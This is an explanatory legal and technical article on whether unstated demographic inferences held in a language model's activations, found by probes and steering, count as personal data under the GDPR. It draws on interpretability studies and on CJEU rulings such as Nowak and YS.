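# Do demographic inferences held only in a model's activations count as processing personal data?

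## What is an inference held only in a model's activations?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, converts text into long lists of numbers. Some of those numbers can encode characteristics of the person typing, including ones the person never mentioned, such as their likely gender, race, social class or political leaning. The model can then recommend one job over another based on such a characteristic without mentioning it. An unstated inference is a guess of this kind that is encoded in the numbers but does not appear in the output.

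The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is Europe's main law on what organisations may do with information about people. It gives individuals rights over their "personal data" and places duties on whoever processes that data. The GDPR clearly covers a database entry that lists a named customer as female. It is unsettled whether it also covers an unlabelled pattern of numbers in a model's activations that has the same meaning and may vanish within seconds. No court appears to have ruled on this.

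An invented user, Anna, signs in to a chatbot service, gives her first name, says that she does ballet and asks what career would suit her. Inside the model, her name and hobby produce numbers that represent "female". The model suggests nursing, though neither it nor Anna has mentioned gender. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found similar effects in real experiments: first names and sports trigger representations of gender, and a remembered sport can tilt career advice towards the matching stereotype.

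### From text to activations

Software splits the text of Anna's message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Barberá and Popa-Fabre, 2025), written for the Council of Europe's data protection committee, explains that words that appear in similar contexts in the training text receive similar starting vectors. For example, "ballet" would start out close to "dance" and far from "diesel".

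The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then transforms the result. Both add their output to a running vector for the token. By the upper layers, the vector for the question mark at the end of Anna's question also carries some information about the name, the ballet and the request for advice, all mixed together. In GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied, the running vector has 2,880 numbers and passes through 24 layers, so a single token yields about 69,000 numbers, not counting the values computed inside each layer.

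These numbers are the activations, the values a model computes at each layer as it processes a particular input. The model uses the last layer's vector to score every token in its vocabulary as a possible next word. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. At some point in this loop, "nursing" scores higher than "engineering" because of the activations and the weights that produced them.

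Weights are the fixed numbers that a model learned in training, and they are the same for every user. They encode general patterns, such as that people who write about doing ballet are more often women. They can also encode information about particular people, but they contain nothing about Anna unless she is prominent enough to appear in the training text. Barberá and Popa-Fabre describe the case of a German journalist whom a chatbot falsely linked to the crimes he had covered as a court reporter, because his name kept appearing in articles about them. The model had learned that association during training, whereas it infers Anna's gender only when it processes her message.

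| | Origin | Same for every user? | Usual lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training | Yes | As long as the model is in use |
| Prompt | The user, plus whatever the operator adds | No | Often as long as the chat history |
| Activations | Calculation from the prompt and the weights | No | Until the system has finished with the request |
| Answer | The activations, one token at a time | No | Often as long as the chat history |

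The prompt can contain more than Anna typed that day. Many services store a user's past interactions, and the operator's software can place a remembered fact before a new question. Anna might have mentioned ballet in March, and the software could include that fact when she asks about careers in June. ChatGPT had stored the first names of 15% of its users by June 2024, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, and a first name is enough to trigger a demographic inference.

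### Directions and probes

Researchers who look for demographic attributes in activations start from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes a high-level concept as a direction in the space of its activations, rather than in a cell marked "female", for example. If each vector had three numbers, it would be a point in ordinary three-dimensional space, and a direction would be an arrow along which one could measure the point's position. The arithmetic is the same in 2,880 dimensions. Vectors for messages from users whom the model represents as women lie towards one end of the gender direction, and vectors for messages from users it represents as men lie towards the other.

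To find the arrow, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations and returns an attribute. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti wrote 2,500 messages in which an imaginary user explicitly states a gender, a race and a class. They recorded the activations at the last token and fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, for each attribute at each layer. Every message also mentioned someone with different attributes, such as a poor user's rich neighbour, so that the probe would detect the user's attributes rather than those of anyone else in the text. They could then apply the probe to messages that don't state these attributes and contain only a name, a job or a taste in music.

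The calculation is short enough to do by hand. Suppose that a toy model has just three activations, and that for Anna's message they are (2, −1, 0.5). A gender probe has learned the weights (0.8, −0.6, 0.4), which belong to the probe and not to the chatbot, and a constant of −1, known as the bias. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and then adds the bias:

(2 × 0.8) + (−1 × −0.6) + (0.5 × 0.4) − 1 = 1.6 + 0.6 + 0.2 − 1 = 1.4

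The logistic function turns any score into a number between 0 and 1:

1 / (1 + e^(−1.4)) ≈ 0.80

The probe therefore gives "female" a probability of about 80%. For another user, with activations (−1, 0.5, 1), the score would be −1.7 and the probability about 15%.

The chatbot contains the vector (2, −1, 0.5) but not the figure of 0.80. Someone with access to the activations produces that figure by building a probe, choosing the labels "female" and "male" and doing the calculation. One can therefore argue that no information about Anna's gender exists until a researcher creates it. A possible reply is that a coded entry about a customer concerns that customer even before anyone deciphers it. This reply is stronger if the model itself uses the direction, because part of the system is then already responding to what is encoded.

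A probe alone cannot show that a model uses an attribute, since the attribute may be readable in the activations but play no part in the answer. Researchers test for use by steering, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of the probe's direction while the model is running and checking how the output changes. Subtracting the direction once from Anna's activations leaves (1.2, −0.4, 0.1) and lowers the probability to 0.56, and subtracting it twice lowers the probability to 0.28. If the model's advice then changes from nursing to engineering, the gender direction was probably helping to produce the advice, although a large enough change to the activations can also disturb other things in the model. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran such tests on real models and found that the answers shifted with the steering.

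### When operators keep the numbers

A chatbot's activations are usually short-lived. The system holds them in its processors' memory while it works on the conversation, and later calculations overwrite them. Operators of recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or advertisements a person sees, often store a list of numbers for each user. This list, called a user embedding, condenses the user's history, and the operators feed it to other programs.

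YouTube does this on a very large scale. *TokenMinds* (Liu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, built on Google's Gemini, that converts a person's recent viewing, up to a few thousand videos, and their 50 latest searches into an embedding of 1,152 numbers (4,608 bytes). The system caches the embedding, refreshes it every 24 hours and supplies it to the programs that rank videos on the homepage and elsewhere. By the time of the paper, it had run on all of YouTube's traffic for more than nine months. The model is trained only to predict what people will watch over the next day, but it may still come to encode gender and race where they help the prediction, much as a chatbot may while learning to predict text.

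Activations can be exported or stored for reuse. *PALATE* (2026) describes a system for ranking advertisements in which the user embedding is an activation, the model's 256-number vector at the last token of a consumer's history. The operator exports this vector to a separate ranking program. At the Chinese payment service Alipay, according to *Query as Anchor* (2026), a language model processes each user's history once and caches the intermediate numbers, which Alipay then reuses for purposes such as risk assessment and marketing. An argument that activations fall outside the law because they disappear quickly would not help either operator.

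### What the GDPR covers

The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018. It also binds companies outside the Union if they offer goods or services, including free ones, to people in it or monitor their behaviour there. An American chatbot company with users in Lyon is therefore covered even if it does its computing in Ohio. Each member state has at least one independent supervisory authority that enforces the regulation and investigates complaints. When a company operates across borders, the authority in the country of its main establishment takes the lead. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of these authorities, issues guidelines. Besides complaining to an authority, individuals can seek court remedies and compensation, according to an outline of the regulation by CNPD, Luxembourg's authority, which also lists administrative fines. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU)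 is the final authority on what the text means, and national courts must follow its interpretation.

Article 4(1) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if someone could identify them "directly or indirectly", for example from a name, an online identifier, or factors specific to their cultural or economic identity. The definition does not require the information to be in a particular format, and it does not specify whether anyone must have looked at it. Courts have had to interpret how broadly "relating to" applies.

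Article 4(2) defines processing as "any operation or set of operations which is performed on personal data", whether automated or not. Its examples include collection, storage, use and erasure, and it sets no minimum duration. The duties fall mainly on the controller, which Article 4(7) defines as the person or body that decides the purposes and means of the processing.

Anna's name, hobby and account details are clearly personal data, and the service processes them as soon as it handles her message. The GDPR therefore applies to the chatbot's operator whatever one concludes about activations. The dispute is over whether the inference "female" is a further item of personal data. If it is, Anna may be able to demand a copy of it or have it corrected. Otherwise, her rights cover only what she typed and what the service recorded about her.

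The definition of profiling blurs that division. Article 4(4) covers "any form of automated processing of personal data" that uses the data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person". Its examples include economic situation, health, interests and behaviour, and the words "in particular" leave the list open. Since the definition depends on how a company uses data and does not require a written result, a service could in principle profile Anna without recording any conclusion about her. But "to evaluate" suggests an aim, and the operator of a general-purpose chatbot may not have intended to evaluate anyone's gender.

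Article 9(1) gives some data stronger protection. It prohibits the processing of personal data "revealing racial or ethnic origin", subject to exceptions such as explicit consent. The prohibition also covers political opinions, religious and philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, health, sex life and sexual orientation. The list does not include gender, age or income. Suppose that Anna also gives her surname, and that it triggers a representation of race, as surnames did in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's experiments. The calculation is the same kind as the one behind the guess about her gender, with only the direction changed, but the prohibition may now apply.

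In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, describes as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs, partly by amending the GDPR. The member states' governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards on pseudonymisation, the practice of separating data from the details that identify a person. Their position is a mandate for negotiations and does not itself change the law.

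### Provided, observed and inferred data

In its 2021 guidelines on the targeting of social media users, the EDPB sorts data by how a company obtains them. People supply provided data themselves, for instance by filling in a profile. Observed data, such as a phone's location, come from people's use of a service or device. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a platform or advertiser creates or derives inferred data from people's browsing or their interest in an activity, often by profiling them.

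Anna provided her name, her mention of the ballet and her question. The service may have observed that she wrote from a phone late at night. The model inferred "female". These categories can mix in practice. YouTube's embedding combines what people watched, which is observed, with what they typed into the search box, which is provided, and it would be hard to tell how much each contributed to any of the embedding's 1,152 numbers.

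An advertising platform that deduces a visitor's gender from her browsing and writes "female, 80%" in her profile creates an ordinary record of inferred data. Someone at the company decided to have that field, an employee can look it up, and the visitor can dispute it if it is wrong. The chatbot may have made the same guess about Anna, with as much effect on what it tells her, but there is no field to look up, and perhaps nobody decided there should be one. The guess can also be wrong, as it would be for a man who dances and has an ambiguous first name.

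### The questions for a court

If Anna sued over the nursing advice, she would need evidence that the representation existed and that it influenced the answer, and the conversation alone cannot supply either. On the law, the court would have to decide the following:

1. Do activations that represent "female" amount to information relating to Anna, even if nobody has read them and even if they are wrong?
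2. Is she identifiable, given that the numbers do not name her but her account ties the conversation to her?
3. Does a calculation that takes milliseconds, and that the operator never asked for, count as an operation on personal data? Does the answer change when an operator stores the result, as YouTube stores its embeddings?
4. In the variant with the surname, do the activations reveal racial origin within the meaning of Article 9(1)?
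5. Who is the controller: the company that trained the model, the business that put it in front of Anna, or both?
6. If the GDPR does apply, what must the controller tell her, and how could it correct or erase a guess that exists only as a direction among thousands of numbers, and that may be gone by the time she asks?

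## Do chatbots infer their users' demographics without saying so?

All six questions presuppose that the model represented Anna as female, and her complaint about the nursing advice also presupposes that this affected the answer. Researchers have made three separate claims about this kind of behavior. In Anna's case, the first is that a model can infer her gender from her messages if someone asks it to. The second is that the model encodes her gender in its activations even when nobody asks. The third is that the encoded gender changes the answers she gets. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a model could be able to infer gender but never do so in an ordinary chat, or it could encode gender without this affecting its advice.

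### Guessing on request

The oldest and strongest evidence shows that language models can infer people's demographics. In 2023 Staab and colleagues found that models could infer personal attributes from people's Reddit comments almost as well as human readers. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) ran a similar test on the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They also collected each user's age, gender and country. They removed every message that a classifier had flagged as an explicit statement about age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. Then they asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to guess each user's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages.

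The researchers scored the guesses with a weighted F1, which combines how often the model was right when it named a group with the share of that group's members it found. A perfect score is 1. Llama scored 0.51 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.86 for country. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.23, 0.52 and 0.26. A conventional classifier using features of the histories scored 0.48, 0.64 and 0.52, so Llama was only slightly better for age. For 212 of the Indian users, the researchers also tested religion and voting preference, which are closer to the GDPR's list of sensitive data. Llama scored 0.71 for religion and 0.52 for voting preference.

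The model's written explanations show that many of its errors followed stereotypes. It treated technical questions as a sign that the user was male, and classified 165 of the 360 women as men. It correctly identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over, partly because it treated interest in current technology as a sign of youth.

The researchers asked Llama 3.3 for these attributes and it wrote down its guesses, so the guesses are ordinary inferred data rather than unstated inferences. The people had also been talking to a different model, ChatGPT. The results therefore show what a company could extract from its chat logs, but they don't show what ChatGPT had encoded about anyone during the conversations.

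### Reading the activations

Researchers need probes to detect inferences that a chatbot doesn't state. In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B, an earlier Meta model, using conversations in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat played users of a particular age, gender, education level or socioeconomic status. The probes identified these attributes with 94–98% accuracy, and the team used them to build a dashboard that let people see and change how the model represented them. Chen, Wu and colleagues later found similar directions in the activations of several open models (*What Kind of User Are You?*).

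The accuracy of 94–98% came from activations recorded after the researchers added a prompt about the user. Probes that read the activations at the end of the user's own message scored 91–96%. The difference is small, but the method affects what the probes show about the model's representations. Adding the words "I think the gender of this user is" makes the model prepare to name a gender, so its activations may contain a guess that it would not otherwise have made.

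Another weakness of these conversations is that an AI wrote the users' lines, with no limits on which cues it included. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, controlled the cues by building 14,000 conversations from templates. They trained probes only on introductions, in which the user either stated an attribute or revealed nothing. Including the second kind allowed a probe to return "no information". They then applied the probes to conversations in which the user never stated the attribute but mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits stereotypically associated with a group.

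When the simulated user asked directly, for example "What is my race?", the three models in the study named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers. But after conversations full of stereotypically Asian items, probes of the activations in Google's Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of cases, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero. When such a user asked Llama for a story about a festival "from my culture", it wrote one filled with Korean street food and K-pop.

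This is close to a laboratory example of an unstated inference, with two reservations. First, the researchers added a version of the "I think" sentence before reading the activations. Second, a probe has to return one of its classes, whatever the input. In neutral conversations, the age probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child", although nothing suggested that the user was one.

In a December 2025 study, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti read the activations at the last token of the user's own message, without adding a sentence. They studied four open models: Magistral 24B from France, Qwen3 14B from China, and GPT-OSS 20B and the small OLMo2-1B from the United States. Besides the 2,500 messages that state a gender, race and class, they used 500 that reveal none of these, taken from existing collections of factual questions and programming problems. They translated a quarter of all the messages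 into ten other languages. They measured the probes by AUC. For gender, this is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen woman's message as more female than a randomly chosen man's, so guessing gives 0.5. The average AUC across the three attributes was at least 0.99 for the larger models and 0.92 for OLMo.

They then gave the same probes messages that contained only indirect cues:

- Names: for Magistral, the AUC was 0.989 for gender from common American first names and 0.984 for race from surnames.
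- Jobs: across 50 occupations, the probe's gender score rose with the actual share of women in the job. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely, was 0.87 for Qwen, 0.82 for GPT-OSS and 0.79 for Magistral. The class score tracked hourly wages less closely, with correlations of 0.70 for GPT-OSS, 0.43 for Magistral and 0.40 for Qwen.
- Tastes and hobbies: GPT-OSS put 80% of pairs of items in the same order as American survey respondents had on gender and race, and 68% on class. The results were uneven, though. Magistral agreed with the respondents on only 58% of pairs of sports when it came to gender, where chance would give 50%.

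OLMo's developers have published its training text, so the researchers could also look there for the origin of these associations. In a sample of ten billion tokens, they estimated the share of women among the people described as doing each job or sport. These shares correlated with OLMo's gender representation at 0.80 for jobs and 0.78 for sports.

### What the wording already reveals

A probe can score well because the model has inferred something about the user, or merely because the text makes the attribute obvious. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposed a way to separate the two and applied it in October 2026 to the Llama-2 probes from 2024. The formula is:

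share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score achievable from simple features of the input. Garg measured it with a text baseline, a classifier trained on counts of the words, word pairs and short letter sequences in each conversation, without using a language model. The ceiling is the best score anyone could achieve from the full input. Garg set it to 1 because it could not be estimated for these conversations. The difference between ceiling and floor is the headroom, the range in which a probe can show that the model has added something.

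| Attribute | Text baseline | Probe after a prompt about the user | Probe at the end of the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

For gender, the better probe scores 0.94 and the text baseline 0.92, so the probe closes a quarter of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Even that may be noise, because the baseline's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.89 to 0.94. For age, the baseline is already so close to perfect that a probe has almost no room to improve on it. The probes that read the end of the user's message are more relevant to inferences nobody asked for, and they all scored below the text baseline.

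Garg concluded that the published accuracies can neither establish nor rule out that Llama-2 had a representation of its users. Suppose that every conversation with a "female" user contained a phrase such as "as a mum". A word counter would identify nearly all of these users. A probe would do just as well, whether the model had combined many clues into a representation of the user or had only carried the word "mum" forward in its activations. With a floor of 0.92 or higher, the test cannot distinguish between these two cases.

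Researchers can run a better test by training both the probe and the text baseline on one kind of text and testing them on another. The test text must still contain some clue to the attribute, since a chatbot has only the text to go on. But the baseline can use only the connections between wording and attribute found in its own training examples, while the language model can also use what it learned from billions of other documents.

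Garg gave an example from research on whether models represent the truth of statements. A text baseline trained on comparisons between numbers scored 0.49 on statements about Spanish translations, which is no better than guessing. Probes trained on the same comparisons scored 0.97, closing (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94 of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, so wording cannot explain their result.

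### Does transfer answer the objection?

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's experiment has the same structure. A text baseline trained on their explicit messages would learn that "woman" indicates a woman but next to nothing about "Connor" or "plumber", so it should do little better than chance on names and jobs. They did not report such a baseline, but an AUC of 0.989 on first names would be very hard to reach by matching words. The link between name and gender must come from the model, and to that extent transfer answers Garg's objection.

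It is less certain what the direction means. When a user writes "I'm a nurse", the activations may encode that this user is probably female, or only that nursing is a female-dominated job, which is not necessarily information about the user. To guard against the second possibility, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti included other people with different attributes in the training messages. They also tested sentences such as a pregnant user's description of a man who gave up his seat for her, and the probes still identified the user's own attributes. These checks make it more likely that the direction describes the user, although their examples rely on stated attributes and family roles. A message such as "my brother is a nurse" would be a harder test.

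Probes trained on explicit statements about the user also work much less well on real conversations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on messages that begin with such a statement, then applied them to real chats with three open models. The macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all groups equally, fell from 0.98–0.99 to 0.39–0.43. They scored the probes against the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, not against the user's real demographics, so the drop cannot be due to users who don't fit the model's stereotypes. Probes trained on real chats scored 0.70–0.72 on such chats. The direction that represents "female" after "I'm a woman" may therefore differ from the one that represents it in an ordinary conversation.

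*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used two collections of conversations whose real users had reported their own demographics. Even probes trained on these conversations reached a macro F1 of only about 0.4 at best when choosing among all the groups, and about 0.7 when choosing between two equally common ones. The researchers also asked a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess seven attributes from a single conversation. It did better than always guessing the most common group for only two attributes, gender and English proficiency.

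Some evidence points the other way. The poster for *What Kind of User Are You* (2025) reports that probes trained on synthetic conversations identified real Reddit users' gender from their comments with 89.5% accuracy. The right comparison would be a text baseline trained on the same synthetic conversations. In Garg's tests, a gender baseline trained on GPT-3.5's conversations scored 0.76 on those of Llama-2-Chat, so 89.5% might well beat such a baseline, but Reddit comments are a different kind of text.

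The results may differ partly because the models were given different amounts of text. Zaman and Garimella gave Llama whole histories, which averaged roughly a thousand messages per person, and its gender predictions were typically correct and stable after the first 5%, or around 50 messages. Kimi was given only one conversation. A chatbot without memory may encode little about its user's demographics from a few neutral sentences, but it may encode far more if its operator supplies a name, a job and a list of hobbies from earlier chats.

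### What steering adds

Steering can show that a model uses a direction, which comparison with a text baseline cannot. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's steering tests are good evidence that the models can use directions for race, gender and class. When the researchers asked whether the user's parents were from France or Nigeria, the answers shifted gradually from one country to the other as they pushed the activations further along the race direction. Pushing along the gender direction changed the model's answer for the user's first name from Max to Luna, and pushing along the class direction moved the user's supposed home between the South Bronx and Manhattan.

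All three questions, however, ask the model to guess something about the user. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) has a similar limitation. It traces which neurons contribute when the model has to fill in the gender field of a Wikipedia-style fact box about a user who has mentioned, for example, that they like lifting heavy weights. Such experiments show how a model arrives at a demographic guess on request, but they do not show that it uses the same components when the user asks for career advice.

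Holmov and colleagues measured how much steering a model on one user attribute affects its answers about others. Their best method changed Llama 3.1's answer about the chosen attribute in 78% of cases, compared with 13% for a random push of the same size. It also changed the answers about the other attributes in 37% of cases on average. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández could steer their models back towards an identity that the user had stated, but steering towards "no information" generally failed. After this steering, the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often when the user asked for a story or a recommendation. An operator might therefore be unable to delete an inference by steering the model towards a neutral state.

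### Does the inference change the advice?

To test career advice, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti put a remembered fact about the user, such as a sport they play, into the model's instructions. The user then asked which of two jobs, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female, would suit them better. The researchers used 200 pairs of jobs and repeated each question five times.

When the sport was associated with men, GPT-5 chose the stereotypically male job 82.7% of the time. For sports associated with women, the paper's main text says that GPT-5 still chose the male job in 62.5% of cases, but the chart's caption says that 62.5% of its recommendations were stereotypical, meaning that it chose the female job. The gap between the two groups of users is therefore either about 20 or about 45 percentage points. GPT-5 also refused more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as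 a woman", even though its recommendations varied with the sport, which only hinted at the user's gender.

This result is purely behavioural, because OpenAI does not publish GPT-5's weights and the researchers could not observe its activations. The model might have inferred a gender from the sport and a job from the gender, or it might have linked the sport to the job directly, since someone who boxes may seem suited to physical work whatever their gender. The same researchers gave GPT-OSS only a first name and asked it to recommend a sport. It suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often for female-sounding names, and jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often for male-sounding ones. A name has no obvious link to powerlifting except through gender, so a direct association is less plausible here.

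The subject of a conversation may affect higher-stakes advice more than the user's demographics do. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues added questions about salaries, benefits, law, medicine and politics to the end of real conversations and compared the answers. Where the average recommended salary differed significantly between demographic groups, the two groups furthest apart differed by about $360 on average and $571 at most. Recommendations differed by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations. Talk of luxury travel raised the recommended salary, and talk of budgets or job hunting lowered it.

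They also compared pairs of users. When two people had discussed the same topic, Gemma's salary recommendations for them differed by an average of $1,494 if they belonged to the same demographic group and $1,508 if they did not. When they had discussed different topics, the average differences were $1,678 and $1,681. Changing the topic thus added about $180 to the difference, while changing the group added at most $14. But some groups discuss certain topics more than others do. Younger people, for instance, talked more about job hunting and received slightly lower salary recommendations. A model can treat groups differently in this way without representing anyone's age.

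Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, linked activations more directly to ordinary answers. They generated pairs of dialogues that differed only in whether the user's messages contained demographic cues, such as slang or a cultural reference, and ended each with the same request for five film recommendations. The more the cues changed the activations at certain layers, the more the recommendations changed, with correlations of up to 0.87. Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations in all five models tested, while cues associated with white users did not change them in any.

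They then removed the direction associated with a cue while the model was producing its recommendations, a task that had nothing to do with guessing who the user was. This could suppress the shift, often more effectively than an instruction to ignore demographics, although they could not always remove one attribute's influence without affecting another's. The direction was an average over dialogues with many different cues, so it probably captured something that they had in common. This weakens the objection that a user who mentions Kwanzaa may get films about Black culture because of the subject, and not because the model has inferred a race.

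Newer commercial models seem more restrained, at least on some subjects. The forum author who had replicated the Llama-2 probes in *What gives you away* ran informal tests of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 in August 2026. In fiction, the models gave a character called José an income of about $42,000 and one called Wei about $111,000. When users with those names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed the same income for both. Requests signed "Emily" and "Michael" got the same advice, and all 40 responses about chest symptoms told the user to take the symptoms seriously, whatever the user's name.

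In another of these tests, one user mentioned Aspen and boarding school and another mentioned double shifts and an unheated flat. When asked afterwards, Gemini guessed that the first user's income was $800,000 or more and the second's was about $85,000, but it had recommended similar salaries for them, $147,500 and $145,000. Book and travel recommendations did change with a user's writing style. The author tentatively suggests that developers have trained the models not to act on such inferences where doing so would look like discrimination. The tests were small, and Gemini's later guess does not prove that it had encoded the income when it recommended the salary.

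These results do not contradict the ones for GPT-5, which came from a test of an older model that used a remembered sport as the cue and forced a choice between two jobs. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels as cues, and finds that the conclusions depend on the cue. For example, a model whose answers don't change with the name Emily may still answer differently when the cue is ballet. On present evidence, open models can represent a user's demographics without being asked to when the cues are strong, and these representations can change recommendations for films and other matters of taste. There is much weaker evidence that this happens when the leading commercial models give consequential advice.

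### Inferable from the text, or inferred by the model?

A text baseline measures what someone could learn from Anna's message, whereas a probe, at its best, measures what the model did with it. The difference may matter in law, because "female" can be inferred from her message whether or not a model processes it. If a court considered that enough, the information would already be in the chat log, and Anna would gain nothing by proving what happened in the activations. If the court instead required that the operator's system had actually made the inference, she would need evidence about the model, and a high probe score without a text baseline would not be enough.

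The difference between a user's messages and what a model infers from them is clearest when the inference is wrong. When Zaman and Garimella asked Llama 3.3 to guess people's gender, it guessed that many women were men. If a model represents a woman who writes about Linux as a man, she can't fix the error by correcting her messages, because nothing in them is false. "Male" comes from the model's associations, and if it counts as information about her at all, it exists only in the system that produced it.

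A chatbot can also give stereotyped advice without inferring gender. It might have suggested nursing to Anna only because ballet and nursing often appear together in its training text. She would have received the same advice and might have a discrimination complaint, but there would be no inference for her to access or correct. She cannot learn from averages over thousands of test messages whether the chatbot inferred her gender in her own conversation. To find out, someone would have to examine the activations from that conversation, or recompute them from the saved prompt using the same version of the model.

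## Is an unstated inference information relating to a person?

Suppose an expert recomputes Anna's activations, finds that they represented "female" and shows by steering that this led the chatbot to suggest nursing. A court would still have to decide whether the representation is personal data. Under Article 4(1) of the GDPR, it must be information and relate to a person. The person must also be identifiable, which is a separate condition.

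Most of the leading rulings on these words interpret the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced in 2018. They still matter because the CJEU has held that the definitions in the two laws have the same meaning (*European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), or *SRB*).

### What counts as information

The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 4/2007 on the concept of personal data* is a standard guide to the definition. The Working Party was the EU's advisory body on data protection until the EDPB succeeded it in 2018. Its opinions do not bind courts, though the CJEU has since used very similar wording.

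The Working Party read "any information" to cover facts as well as opinions and predictions, such as an insurer's belief that a customer "is not expected to die soon". The information need not be true or proven, since the law gives people a way to challenge errors. Personal data can be in any format, including binary code in a computer's memory, and need not be in a structured database.

One of the Working Party's examples comes close to an inference that nobody has written down. During a custody case, a girl draws her family as part of a psychiatric test. The drawing contains no statements about anyone, but the Working Party thought it could be personal data about the girl because it provides information about her mood and her feelings towards her relatives. It also reveals something about her parents' behaviour, so they might have a right to see it. Anna's case is not quite the same, because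 the test was done to learn such things, whereas nobody ran the chatbot to learn her gender.

### Content, purpose or effect

The Working Party also set out three ways in which information can relate to a person, which Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), summarise:

- Content: the information is about the person.
- Purpose: someone uses the information, or is likely to use it, to evaluate the person, treat them in a certain way or influence their status or behaviour.
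- Effect, which the Working Party called "result": the information is likely to have an impact on the person's rights and interests.

SCL's *Tissue Samples and Graffiti*, a commentary on the opinion, explains that any one of these is enough. For example, the value of a house is information about a building, but it becomes personal data when a tax office uses it to work out what the owner owes.

The CJEU adopted this test in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant, had failed an exam four times. In 2010 he asked the accountants' institute for all the personal data it held about him. It sent him 17 documents but withheld his exam script, which it did not regard as personal data. Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner agreed and declined to investigate his complaint.

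The CJEU ruled that Nowak's answers and the examiner's comments on them were his personal data. The comments met all three criteria: their content assessed his performance, their purpose was to record that assessment, and their effect could be to keep him out of the profession. They were also the examiner's personal data, because the same information can relate to several people. The exam questions were not Nowak's personal data.

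The Commissioner and the Irish government had objected that candidates would gain rights of access and correction over their scripts. The Court replied that these consequences could not affect whether a script was personal data. If it were not, it would also fall outside the rules on data quality and lawful processing, and outside the regulator's supervision.

### The residence file

Three years earlier the Court had taken a narrower view in *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014). When someone applied for a Dutch residence permit, a case officer wrote an internal document called a minute. It listed the applicant's details, including gender, ethnicity and religion, summarised their statements, and analysed how the law applied to the applicant's case. In a detailed analysis, the officer might discuss whether the applicant's story was credible.

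The immigration service used to release minutes on request. It stopped in 2009, saying that the workload was too high, that applicants misread the analyses and that staff tended to write less down. Three applicants, YS, M and S, went to court after the service refused to release their minutes. YS had not received a permit, while M and S had received permits without being told why.

The CJEU held that the applicants' details were personal data wherever they appeared in the minute, including in the legal analysis, but that the analysis itself was not personal data. At most, it was information about how the authority had assessed and applied the law. The Court added that people have a right of access so that they can check their data and have errors corrected, and an applicant could not check the accuracy of a legal analysis that way. Giving access to the analysis would serve the openness of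 public administration, which was not the directive's purpose.

### Can both rulings be right?

A case officer's doubts about an applicant's story closely resemble an examiner's comments on an exam answer, because both assess a particular person and can affect that person's future. Yet in *YS* the Court did not ask whether the analysis related to the applicants by its purpose or effect. Korff (2014), a professor of international law, objected that the judgment directly contradicted the Working Party's opinion and seriously limited the concept of personal data.

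The Court also reasoned differently in the two cases. In *YS* it supported its narrow reading by considering what a right of access would achieve, whereas in *Nowak* it refused to let the resulting rights decide what counted as personal data. It did not overrule *YS* but cited it as a contrast, since exam answers and comments, unlike the legal analysis, could be checked for accuracy and for whether the institute still needed to keep them.

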